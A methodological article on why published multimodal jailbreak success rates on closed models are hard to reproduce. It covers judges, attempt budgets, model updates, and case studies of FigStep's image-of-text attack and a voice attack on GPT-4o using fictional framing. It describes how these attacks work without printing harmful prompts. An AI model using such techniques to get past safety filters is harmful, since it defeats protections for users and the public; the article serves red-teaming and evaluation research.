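# Reproducing Multimodal Jailbreak Results on Closed Models That Change Without Notice

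## What a jailbreak result claims and what it means to reproduce it

A multimodal jailbreak uses an image, a recording or another input beyond plain text to make an AI model give an answer its safety rules should have blocked. Many of the most widely used models that accept such inputs, including those behind ChatGPT, are closed. The company that built the model does not release its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it outputs), and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Researchers who find such an attack usually publish how often it worked. When someone else tries the attack a few months later, the success rate often differs, and it is hard to say why.

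*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that safety training is commonly strongest for text, so a picture or a recording gives a user another way to convey or disguise a harmful request. The disguise can be simple. The survey describes work in which asking harmful questions as audio had high success rates, and other work in which changing the language or accent raised the rate substantially.

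### How testers arrive at a success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). A tester takes a list of harmful requests, turns each one into an adversarial input (the exact image, audio file or text that the attack sends) and submits it to the model. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, decides whether the model's answer counts as harmful. The tester also sets an attempt budget, the number of tries each request gets before it counts as a failure. The ASR is the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded.

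Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate (ASR), despite its name, counts requests and not attacks. Suppose a tester tries each of 20 harmful requests five times, producing 100 answers. The judge marks nine answers as harmful, and those nine belong to six different requests. The ASR is 6 out of 20, or 30%, although only 9% of the answers were harmful. A tester who tried each request once could expect an ASR near 9% from the same attack on the same model.

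The budget, or number of tries allowed per request, can greatly change the success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack that works once in a hundred tries reaches a success rate of about 60% when each request gets 90 independent tries. The choice of judge can change the rate even more. For one set of text attacks, they got 96.0% with a rule that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were.

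Even a fairly good judge distorts a low rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for tests with one try per request:

expected ASR = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true success rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true success rate))

If an attack works on 10% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, the expected measured ASR is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, nearly three times the true rate. An ASR reported without its budget and judge is therefore very hard to interpret, let alone reproduce. For audio attacks, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) notes that studies often differ in their models, prompts, budgets and success criteria all at once.

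### What lies between the request and the answer

A tester who attacks a closed model is attacking a deployed system, which includes the model and everything around it that shapes the answer. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide such a system into five layers: the supply of the model, the software that runs it, the interface that receives requests, the assembly of the context (standing instructions, the user's input, retrieved documents), and the output. With an ordinary public API, the provider controls the first three layers, and the developer who builds on the API assembles the context.

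Take a tester who sends one image and a line of text through such an interface. The order of the steps can vary between services, but the request travels roughly like this:

1. The tester's program encodes the image and sends it, with the text and some settings, to an endpoint, which is an address plus a model name.
2. The service resizes the image if it exceeds the limits for that model.
3. A safety filter, which is a separate check outside the main model, may reject the input.
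4. The application adds its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request.
5. The model generates an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece.
6. A filter on the output may withhold the answer or cut it short.
7. The tester's program receives an answer, a refusal or an error message.

The second step can make two tests of the same file differ. Under OpenAI's documented resizing rules, a 2048 × 2048 pixel image sent at the "high" detail setting reaches GPT-6 Astra at 1600 × 1600 and the older GPT-4o at 768 × 768. An attack that depends on fine detail may not work at the smaller size.

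Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check both the prompt and the answer for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A blocked prompt produces an error, while a blocked answer usually comes back empty, with a flag that gives the content filter as the reason. A tester who records both as "refused" loses the record of which stage stopped the attack, and may count a block by the filter as a refusal by the model.

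A voice request goes through more processing steps. First, the service may clean up the recording, and Microsoft offers noise suppression and echo cancellation to do so. Next, in a turn-based system, a detector decides when the speaker has started and stopped. In the sample settings of OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, half a second of silence ends the turn, so a pause that long can split an attack recording in two. The audio then goes to the model. According to OpenAI, its Realtime models process audio directly while a separate speech recognition model writes the transcript, which may differ from the Realtime model's interpretation. The transcript in a tester's log therefore doesn't prove how the voice model interpreted the recording.

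Newer voice systems listen and speak continuously instead of taking turns. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that work this way and can hand harder work to other models. Checks run on both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation, and the system can steer or interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. An attack may therefore get part of an answer before the system interrupts, so the judge needs a rule for scoring partial answers.

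### Three claims that papers run together

A jailbreak paper often shows one striking example, reports an attack success rate (ASR), and concludes that the model is unsafe. These three claims need different tests.

The narrowest claim is that a specific input drew a harmful answer at least once, on a particular day. To reproduce it, a tester replays the saved file and text with the same settings and access route. One clearly harmful answer shows that the weakness is there now, whichever version of the model produced it. A refusal on the first try shows very little, since the original researchers may have needed thirty tries. The tester also needs the original file, because a picture copied from a published paper has often been rescaled and compressed, and a recording played through a loudspeaker and captured again is no longer the same audio.

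The claim that this method works is broader, because a method is a recipe for making inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as a process that takes a system to build the attack on, a set of requests and a judge, and produces ways of altering a request. Researchers often build an attack on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on a closed one. Testing the claim means regenerating the attack from the published recipe, preferably on requests the original paper did not use. Replaying the old files is not enough, because a provider could block them without stopping the method from working.

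Two teams that regenerate an attack from the same recipe can choose different settings and correctly report different attack success rates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) treats an attack as a family of variants with adjustable settings, and argues that a single success rate is incomplete without information on how success varies across the family.

The broadest claim is that this model is weak. It covers the whole deployed system and, at least by implication, requests and attacks beyond those in the paper. Testing it requires trying a broad set of harmful requests on the current system, both with several attacks and with no attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a text-only test of eight open-weight models, shows why the requests with no attack are needed. The models gave unsafe answers 18.65% of the time under attack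 and 11.08% of the time without one. Without the second figure, a reader would attribute too many of the unsafe answers to the attacks.

A new measurement of this kind describes the system on the day of the test. A low result may mean that the model has improved, so the older claim could still have been true when it was made.

### What a reproduction is, and why one can fail

In ordinary laboratory work, reproducing a result means repeating the procedure and getting the same outcome. A tester cannot fully repeat the procedure on a closed model, because the provider controls part of the apparatus. A workable definition of a reproduction is a second test that matches the claim in question, holds fixed everything the tester controls (requests, inputs or recipe, settings, route, attempt limit, judge), records what the tester can observe of the rest, and gets a result that differs from the first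 by no more than chance would explain.

Agreement under these terms is useful even when nobody can prove that the system is the same, but disagreement is harder to interpret. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that if a model name always referred to the same system, a failed repeat would mean either that the original claim was wrong or that the methods differed. Because providers change the system behind a name, the system may also have changed, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. In practice, there are seven possible reasons for a failed repeat.

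- The model changed. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days; the name, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount, stayed the same throughout. Announced updates can keep a name too: OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- A safety filter changed, while the model did not. Microsoft lets customers configure its filters, and when the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered with an error note in the response. An original success could date from such a moment.
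- The testers used different access routes. GPT-Live-1 appeared first in ChatGPT; OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced its arrival in the programming interface in September, with more control for developers over how it speaks and acts. A result from the app need not hold there.
- The inputs are missing. Maple and colleagues withhold their exact attack prompts, templates and code, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers cannot train on them. Authorised reviewers can get access. Everyone else has to build a substitute.
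- Chance. Identical requests can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next, and a small test can miss an attack that still works.
- The judges differed. A second team with a stricter judge will report a lower figure for the very same answers.
- The original figure was too high. The first judge may have flagged harmless answers, a tendency that Maple and colleagues found in AI judges, or the researchers may have reported only their best setting. Sometimes the requests are the problem. In the political category of one well-known test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten supposedly harmful requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

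Several of these can act together, and they can also make a result seem to reproduce when it doesn't. For example, a lenient judge can score an attack as successful even though the provider has blocked it.

Researchers need to tell these cases apart because they test new defences against old attacks, and a defence looks effective against an attack that had already stopped working. A provider that receives a report has to reproduce the failure before it can fix it, and has to retry the attack afterwards before it can say that the fix worked.

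Regulators may act on a finding about a system that no longer exists. After reports in late December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in Europe and the United States intervened. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to correct the problem. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company took both offline. Officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the directive did not specify the national security concerns. If so, the company had no stated input, method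 or measurement that it could try to reproduce.

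## Two published attacks and what later tests found

Two attacks on OpenAI models, one delivered as an image and one as speech, had high published success rates. A different team later reported results for each that made the attack look almost useless. OpenAI may have fixed both weaknesses before the later tests, since both original teams told the company about their attacks before submitting or publishing their papers. But the later tests also used different questions, numbers of tries and judges, and the later speech test reached the model by a different route.

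### FigStep and its 34% on GPT-4V

Gong, Ran and colleagues introduced the image attack in *FigStep* in November 2023 and later revised the paper. FigStep draws a harmful request as a picture of text and sends the picture with a typed instruction that looks harmless. The open-weight models in the study join an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers, to a language model, often one trained to refuse harmful text. The researchers argue that this training does not carry over to words shown in a picture.

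The FigStep paper compared showing the model words in a picture with typing the same words as text. On 50 questions, the typed version succeeded 60% of the time with LLaVA and 30% with MiniGPT-4, both open-weight models. The picture succeeded 92% and 90% of the time. Across six open-weight models and 500 questions, FigStep's average success rate was 82.5%, against 44.8% for the plain questions.

FigStep was much less successful on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Gong and colleagues report a success rate of 34%, compared with 18% for plain questions. They attribute the lower performance to a tool OpenAI had described that detects harmful text in images. A variant designed to get past that tool reached 70%.

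The 34% comes with only the note "repeated query 10 times". For the open-weight models, the researchers sent each question five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was harmful. They do not restate that rule for the ten tries on GPT-4V, so the 34% could in principle be a share of answers instead of a share of questions. They also name the 50-question set only for the variant, so it is unclear whether the 34% is based on 50 questions or 500.

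The paper gives eight success rates for GPT-4V and the later GPT-4o, all multiples of 2%. Fifty questions, each counted once, can produce only multiples of 2%, while a test that used 500 questions or counted every answer separately would almost certainly have produced some figures in between. Most likely, 17 of 50 questions drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries, compared with 9 of 50 when the researchers asked the questions plainly. The paper does not give the number of tries for the plain questions. If it was lower than ten, some of the difference between 9 and 17 comes from the extra tries.

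The choice of questions also affects how to interpret the 34%. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of ten topics, checked them by hand, and drew five per topic for the smaller set. Three of the topics are legal, financial and health advice, and one health question asks whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour. On a version of MiniGPT-4, plain questions on these three topics had an average success rate of 67%, against 5% for the other seven. The researchers give no breakdown by topic for GPT-4V. Fifteen of the 50 questions ask for advice, so they could account for most of the 17 successes. If they do, the 34% is weak evidence of whether GPT-4V would help with a crime.

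### The re-test by Chen and colleagues

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) compared 32 attacks, including FigStep, in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*. They collected 1,445 harmful questions from earlier work, including the FigStep team's own set, and scored the answers in two ways. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, flagged one of GPT-4V's answers to FigStep (0.07%) as unsafe. A simpler check found that 8.73% of the answers contained no stock refusal phrase.

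The table sets this test beside the original and beside the GPT-4o result that the FigStep team added when they revised their paper.

| | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4V | Chen and colleagues, GPT-4V | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Paper from November 2023; exact test date unknown | Paper from 2024; exact test date unknown | Later revision; exact test date unknown |
| Named target | "GPT-4V", with no version | gpt-4-vision-preview | "GPT-4o", with no version |
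| Access route | Unknown | Programming interface, judging by the model name | Unknown |
| Inputs | Pictures of text, probably for 50 questions | Pictures of text for 1,445 questions | Pictures of text, probably for 50 questions |
| Attempts | Ten per question | Apparently one per question | Unknown |
| Judge | People | Llama Guard; refusal phrases | People |
| FigStep result | 34% | 0.07%; 8.73% | 48% |
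| Plain questions | 18% | 0.00%; 9.11% | 28% |

Chen and colleagues evidently swapped two model labels when describing their set-up, and the FigStep figures in the middle column belong to gpt-4-vision-preview. They write that they will refer to gpt-4-vision-preview as GPT-4 and to gpt-4-1106-preview as GPT-4V, which would assign the image results to a model that accepts only text. But their own list of models gives gpt-4-vision-preview as the one that takes images, and their results list GPT-4V under the image attacks and GPT-4 under the text attacks. Even the correct model name has no date in it, so a later tester cannot tell from it exactly which version answered.

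Neither of the refusal-phrase figures, 8.73% and 9.11%, corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 1,445, so it is unclear how many GPT-4V answers the team actually scored. The effect on the result is probably small, but a tester would need the exact count to compare the two studies statistically.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

Both teams also ran FigStep on open-weight models, and those results are the best available evidence of how much the two tests differed. LLaVA-1.5 7B is the clearest match because both papers name the same version. Their descriptions of MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM are close, but the teams may have used different releases.

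| Model | Gong and colleagues: plain → FigStep | Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard: plain → FigStep | Chen and colleagues, refusal phrases: FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4% → 84.0% | 17.9% → 25.9% | 99.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 50.6% → 68.0% | 9.7% → 36.0% | 99.9% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% → 87.0% | 7.0% → 16.4% | 100% |

FigStep's success rate on LLaVA fell from 84% to 26% between the two papers, although no provider had updated the model. An open-weight model can therefore serve as an anchor model, a fixed point that shows how much of a difference in results comes from the test itself. Here, the change in test alone cut the success rate by more than two thirds. The refusal-phrase rule, by contrast, inflates success rates because it counts nearly every answer from these models as a success, whether or not the answer is harmful.

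Gong and colleagues measured several of the things that could produce such a fall:

- **Tries.** With one try per question instead of five, the success rate was at most about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM, compared with 90% and 82%.
- **Judge.** When an automated judge replaced the human reviewers, the rates on three open-weight models dropped by 18 to 20 percentage points. In one case the automated judge passed a general guide to drafting a contract, which the reviewers had counted as a violation because the question asked for unsupervised legal work.
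- **Sampling.** Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 increased the rate on MiniGPT-4 from 58% to 90%.
- **Appearance of the picture.** Handwritten text in place of the standard typeface cut the rate on MiniGPT-4 from 72% to 22%, as scored by the automated judge. LLaVA was less sensitive and went from 72% to 64%.

Chen and colleagues do not report the temperature setting they used or what the pictures they sent to GPT-4V looked like. Their mix of questions also differed, as about 10% were requests for legal, financial or health advice, compared with 30% in the FigStep set.

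The gap is far wider on GPT-4V than on the open-weight models, and the number of tries cannot explain it. If 17 questions each drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries, at least 17 of the 500 answers (3.4%) were harmful. At that rate, 1,445 single tries would produce about 49 harmful answers, but Llama Guard found one. Chance cannot plausibly explain a shortfall that large either.

The judge might explain much of the difference. Under the refusal-phrase rule, 8.73% of answers counted as successes, well above 3.4%. Even this figure could be too low, because the list of refusal phrases includes fragments such as "As an" and "I must", which can also appear in answers that comply. So the two papers do not necessarily contradict each other on how often GPT-4V gave answers that a human reviewer would have judged harmful.

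The original test and the re-test differ on whether FigStep helped. Gong and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-4V. In the re-test, it made almost no difference when scored by Llama Guard and did slightly worse than asking plainly when scored by the refusal-phrase rule. A badly built copy of the attack probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same copy almost quadrupled the rate on MiniGPT-4. The inputs were also available, because the FigStep team had released their code and questions.

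That leaves several explanations. OpenAI could have changed the model or its filters between the two tests. The teams could also have accessed GPT-4V in different ways, since the original paper doesn't say how its team did. Finally, FigStep may have helped mainly with the advice questions, which the second team used less and which Llama Guard may not have counted as harmful. The original team still found 48% on GPT-4o, a later model, which is higher than on GPT-4V. This is some evidence against a lasting fix, but a fix could have applied only to GPT-4V. Separating these explanations would have required sending the original 50 questions to gpt-4-vision-preview ten times each and having people judge the answers.

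### A spoken attack on the ChatGPT app

*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the speech attack, which dates from May 2024, the month OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. At the time, outsiders could reach the voice mode only through the ChatGPT app, so the team worked by hand. They used a text-to-speech model to turn each request into a recording, then played it from a laptop about 10 centimetres from a phone running the app. They held around 1,000 conversations this way. Two of the researchers read each answer and decided whether it addressed the forbidden question.

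They used 30 questions, five from each of six categories such as fraud and hate speech, and asked them in three forms. The questions spoken on their own succeeded 23.3% of the time (7 out of 30). They then had the speech model read each question aloud with each of five text jailbreaks that had worked well on earlier models, and these succeeded 3.3% of the time (5 out of 150). Finally, they wrapped each question in a short piece of fiction, in three versions, and the rate rose to 77.8% (70 out of 90).

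Shen and colleagues present their result as an increase in success rate from 3.3% to 77.8%. The 3.3% is the rate for the old jailbreaks, which did worse than the plain questions with no attack, at 23.3%. Compared with the plain questions, the stories raised the success rate a little over threefold, instead of more than twentyfold. This doesn't change the 77.8%, but 23.3% is the better baseline for a later tester who wants to know how much the attack adds.

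The old jailbreaks failed partly because of how the app handled speech. They took 171 seconds to read out on average, and a natural pause between sentences could make the app reply before the question was read out. The app also gave a short refusal to most of them even when the team attached a harmless question, such as what one plus one is. The researchers suspect that a separate safeguard detects known jailbreaks. The stories took only about eight seconds and worked better when the team spread them over two turns. One version succeeded 73.3% of the time in two turns and 60.0% in one.

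Shen and colleagues describe two designs for ChatGPT's voice mode, and it is unclear which one they attacked. In the older design, one model transcribes the speech, a language model answers the transcript, and a third model reads the answer aloud. In the other, GPT-4o processes the sound directly, and the team treated the app as using this design. Selecting GPT-4o in the app does not prove that the voice mode already worked that way. The older design could also have passed a transcript to GPT-4o, which would make the attack in effect a text jailbreak delivered by speech.

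One of the team's own checks provides weak evidence for the older design. They asked the plain questions in three synthetic voices, and the success rate was identical for all three in every category. A transcript would remove the differences between voices, but a model that processes sound directly could give the same result, especially with only five questions per category.

### What the AHELM benchmark tested

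A year later, the same paper became part of *AHELM* (2025), a much larger benchmark of audio models by researchers at Stanford University, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Hitachi America. The benchmark's safety category is named after the voice jailbreak paper and scores each model by the share of items it refuses. Two dated versions of GPT-4o's audio model refused 97.8% and 99.4% of items. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have patched the weakness since the original paper.

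| | Shen and colleagues | *AHELM* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Ten days, around May 2024 | Between 16 February and 1 June 2025 |
| Named target | GPT-4o voice mode, with no version | gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-10-01 and gpt-4o-audio-preview-2024-12-17 |
| Access route | ChatGPT app on a phone, with speech played aloud | Programming interface, with audio files |
| Inputs | 30 questions: plain, inside text jailbreaks, and inside stories | Probably 180 items based on the same paper; exact mix uncertain |
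| Attempts | Apparently one per question and version; stories in two turns | One per item, at temperature 0 |
| Judge | Two researchers, who checked whether the answer addressed the question | A language model, which checked for refusal |
| Result | Success: 23.3% plain, 3.3% text jailbreaks, 77.8% stories | Refusal: 97.8% and 99.4% |

The benchmark results suggest a patch only if the benchmark included the stories. The *AHELM* paper's example item is a spoken question about removing watermarks from copyrighted images, with no story around it. The recording comes with a typed instruction to listen and reply.

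The published refusal rates narrow down the rest. The benchmark covers 17 systems, and if each item is scored as either refused or not refused, it would take at least 180 items to produce all 17 rates. The original study's material adds up to 180 in at least two ways. One is 30 plain questions plus 150 readings of the old text jailbreaks. Another is 90 recordings of the plain questions, with each of the 30 read in three voices, plus the 90 question-and-story pairings. The first combination seems more likely, because the stories worked best over two turns and the printed example is a single recording.

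The GPT-4o audio models failed to refuse between one and four of AHELM's items. If AHELM left out the stories, the matching figure from the original study is 12 successes out of 180 (6.7%), for the plain questions and text jailbreaks together. A fall from 12 to four or fewer could easily come from the newer model versions, the different route and the different judge, and would be no evidence about the stories. If AHELM included the stories, the matching figure is 91 out of 180. A fall from 91 would mean that something important had changed, though not necessarily because of a patch aimed at this attack.

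*AHELM* also tested three systems in which one model transcribes the recording and the text version of GPT-4o answers the transcript. These refused between 97.8% and 98.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models that received the audio directly. So the difference between direct audio and the transcripts the app may have used does not explain the high refusal rate on these items. An audio-specific fix is not needed to explain it either, because GPT-4o refused the same requests as text.

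Faulty recordings are not the explanation either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53.3% of the items and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Omni refused 51.1%, so the items clearly reached these models in a usable form. Some of their answers may have been harmless or irrelevant, so the refusal rates don't show how often the models gave harmful answers.

The benchmark has no measurement from before the supposed patch. The oldest GPT-4o system it tested dates from October 2024, at least four months after the original study. Shen and colleagues noticed no update to the app during their ten days of testing, but they could have missed an unannounced change, and they recorded no version name that a later tester could request. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to refuse such stories, added a filter, or done neither. The *AHELM* team have published all their prompts and model outputs, so a tester can check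 whether the stories were among the items before trying to explain why they stopped working.

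## Rebuilding an attack when its images or recordings were not released

Chen and colleagues could re-test FigStep with the original material because Gong and colleagues had released it. A tester who has only the paper must rebuild the attack and guess whatever the paper leaves out. If the rebuilt attack fails, the reason may be a wrong guess rather than a change in the model.

Nobody appears to have counted how often multimodal jailbreak papers release their files. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark and archive for text jailbreaks, says that numerous attacks are not reproducible because researchers withheld prompts or code, or relied on programming interfaces that keep changing, but it gives no figure. Official code was available for 22 of the 30 text attacks rebuilt in *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and 7 of the 11 attacks on image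 generators rebuilt in *CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). These shares may not hold for the whole field because both teams chose which attacks to rebuild. Public code also does not always come with the exact inputs.

Even a full release may leave out which model the researchers attacked. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. More than a fifth of the papers left the exact model version at least partly unclear.

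### What to recover before sending a query

A tester needs seven things from the original study, and a wrong guess about any of them can change the result.

- The harmful requests. Substitutes may be easier or harder to get answered. When Chao and colleagues ran a well-known text attack on their own set of requests, it succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported. They put this down mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.
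- The exact image or audio files. A rebuilt file can contain the same words and still differ in text size, accent or compression, any of which may affect the model.
- The accompanying text. For the stronger variant of FigStep, Gong and colleagues adapted the typed instruction to individual questions and kept a second instruction for cases where the first failed. A tester who sends one fixed instruction with every picture is running a weaker attack.
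- The code that generates the inputs, and its random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a random process, and without it the same code can produce a different picture. The code also serves as a check on the paper. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that some papers describe their own methods incorrectly, which a reader can discover only by examining the code.
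- The attempt budget. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, a benchmark of audio jailbreaks, counted one attack as successful if any of 40 rewordings worked. For another, they made 600 edited versions of each recording. A tester who tries one version per request will probably get a much lower rate.
- The stopping rule. Some attacks revise the input after each refusal and stop when an internal judge accepts the answer. If the tester's internal judge is too lenient, the search ends early, on an answer that the final judge then rejects.
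- The judge and its instructions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 answers. A rule that looks for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless answers, and the first version of Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Llama 3 70B did best overall, but only after the team rewrote its instructions, because under an earlier set it often refused to judge at all.

### Why pictures and recordings are harder to rebuild than text

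A tester can copy a text prompt exactly from an appendix, but a description of an image, such as "black text on a white background", doesn't specify the typeface, text size, line breaks or image dimensions.

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how much some of these choices matter. They rendered 1,000 jailbreak prompts as black text on white 1024 × 1024 pixel images and sent each image with a neutral instruction to follow the text in it. GPT-4o judged the answers. They accessed three of the four models through Microsoft's Azure with the safety filters turned off, and ran the fourth, Qwen3-VL, themselves.

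| How the model received the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, 6-pixel text | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Picture, 8-pixel text | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Picture, 10- to 28-pixel text | 5.7–7.7% | 16.4–21.6% | 72.6–75.5% | 41.4–48.2% |
| Picture, 20-pixel text, rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Picture, 20-pixel text, heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
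| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Larger text made the attack much more successful until the models could read the words, but made little difference after that. Some of the remaining variation is probably chance, since the paper gives two results for Qwen3-VL with plain 20-pixel text, 48.2% and 43.4%. A tester who guesses 16 pixels when the original used 20 would probably see no drop in the success rate. A guess of 6 pixels would make the attack nearly useless on GPT-4o and Claude, and the tester might mistake the failure for a patch by the provider.

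The dimensions of the picture matter too, because the service may shrink it. Under OpenAI's resizing rules, 20-pixel text on a 2048 × 2048 picture is only about 7.5 pixels tall when it reaches GPT-4o.

Rotation roughly halved the success rate on Claude and Mistral but made no difference on GPT-4o. A rebuilt picture that works on an anchor model could therefore still be wrong for the closed model. A tester who lacks the pictures also can't substitute typed text, because typed prompts succeeded several times as often as pictures did on GPT-4o.

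The FigStep team's handwriting test showed that the style of the text can matter even when the text is large enough to read. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) covers a related task, in which words laid over a picture mislead a model about whether AI made the picture. Raising the opacity of the words from 5% to 95% increased the success rate from 12.5% to 34.3%, while moving them changed it by less than four percentage points.

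Other attacks use pictures from an image generator. To recreate a picture exactly, a tester needs the generator's version, the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings. If the generator is a closed service, the old version may no longer be available.

To rebuild a recording, the tester also has to choose a voice. Peng and colleagues turned 246 harmful questions into speech and varied the speaker's gender, the accent and the speech-synthesis system. The average success rate across 12 models stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%, so they conclude that the voice has little effect. Some models varied much more. Changing the accent from American to British left the average at 22.1%, but it halved the rate on the open-weight model SALMONN, from 38.6% to 19.1%, and raised it on Spirit LM, also open-weight, from 27.2% to 39.8%. The rate on OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model stayed between 3.2% and 4.1% for every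 voice. These were plain questions, though, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that depend on the voice.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes an attack that tries the same request in different languages, accents, emotions and speaking rates, and counts a success if any version works. On average across ten open-weight models, it succeeded on 45.8% of requests, compared with 7.1% for plain recordings. Without the recordings or the settings used to make them, a later tester would not know which versions had worked.

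A second attack in the same study varied the sound, including its speed, background noise, echo and compression format, and sometimes added silence. It reached 22.3%. The test does not show which of these changes mattered, but a tester who converts a recording to another format or trims its silences may remove part of the attack.

Playing a recording aloud changes it again. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that earlier optimised-audio attacks, which researchers had tested only as files, succeeded much less often when played through a loudspeaker. Someone repeating the voice attack on the ChatGPT app would therefore want the original recordings and a similar arrangement of laptop and phone.

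### How close rebuilt attacks came to the published results

The most detailed evidence on rebuilding comes from text attacks. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 of them, 22 with the original researchers' code and eight from the paper alone. One agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, another wrote the code and checked that it ran, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line and sent it back for corrections. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. The team then tested each attack with the requests, target model and judge from the original paper, as far as possible. For three attacks, GPT-4o replaced human judges.

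On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average is close to zero because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published figure, and six missed it by more than ten. Three of the gaps printed in the paper do not match the success rates beside them. Recalculating from those rates leaves the average difference at +0.26 points and raises the average gap, ignoring direction, to 5.9 points.

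The team's repair procedure also raised the average. If a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the published figure, another agent looked for faults, and the team kept the repaired version if it scored at least as high as before. The team did not do this for attacks that scored too high, although four were more than ten points over. Six attacks went through the procedure, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Going by those figures, the average for all 30 attacks would have been about 1.5 points too low without the repairs.

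To see how much the original code helps, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The rate with the code was higher than the published one partly because the five included the attacks that had most exceeded their published figures. The code made the most difference for GTA, a complicated attack that runs over several turns, raising its success rate from about 51% to 100%.

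If someone misreads the paper when rebuilding an attack, the resulting drop in success rate can look just like a patch to the target model. GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when a different AI model did the planning, and to 94% with no planning step.

A rebuilt attack can also succeed more often than the original. The one that came out 20 points too high did so partly because its retries were more reliable.

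A faithful copy of an attack can still need a different number of tries than the original. Fang and colleagues tested the original and rebuilt versions of an attack that rewords a request in the past tense up to 20 times. Both succeeded on the same two of three requests. On one of those, the original needed one rewording and the rebuilt version needed three, so with a limit of one try the rebuilt attack would have appeared to fail on that request.

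The gaps in this study may come partly from changes that providers made to the models after the original tests, as well as from rebuilding the attacks. All the targets were closed models, which the paper's comparison lists under names such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Sheng and colleagues avoided that problem by testing their 11 rebuilt attacks on open-weight image generators. These attacks use text to make a model draw a forbidden picture. When a result was too far above or below the published figure, the team ran a repair step in which agents could fix only engineering faults. The team then kept whichever version came closer to the published figure. This avoids biasing results upward, but it favours agreement with the published figure even if that figure was wrong.

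The table compares the two studies using averages of the success rates they report. A negative gap means the rebuilt attack was weaker than the published one.

| | Attacks | Average gap, in points | Average size of gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, with original code | 22 | +2.0 | 6.2 |
| Fang and colleagues, paper alone | 8 | −4.5 | 5.2 |
| Sheng and colleagues, with original code | 7 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
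| Sheng and colleagues, paper alone | 4 | −2.5 | 6.6 |

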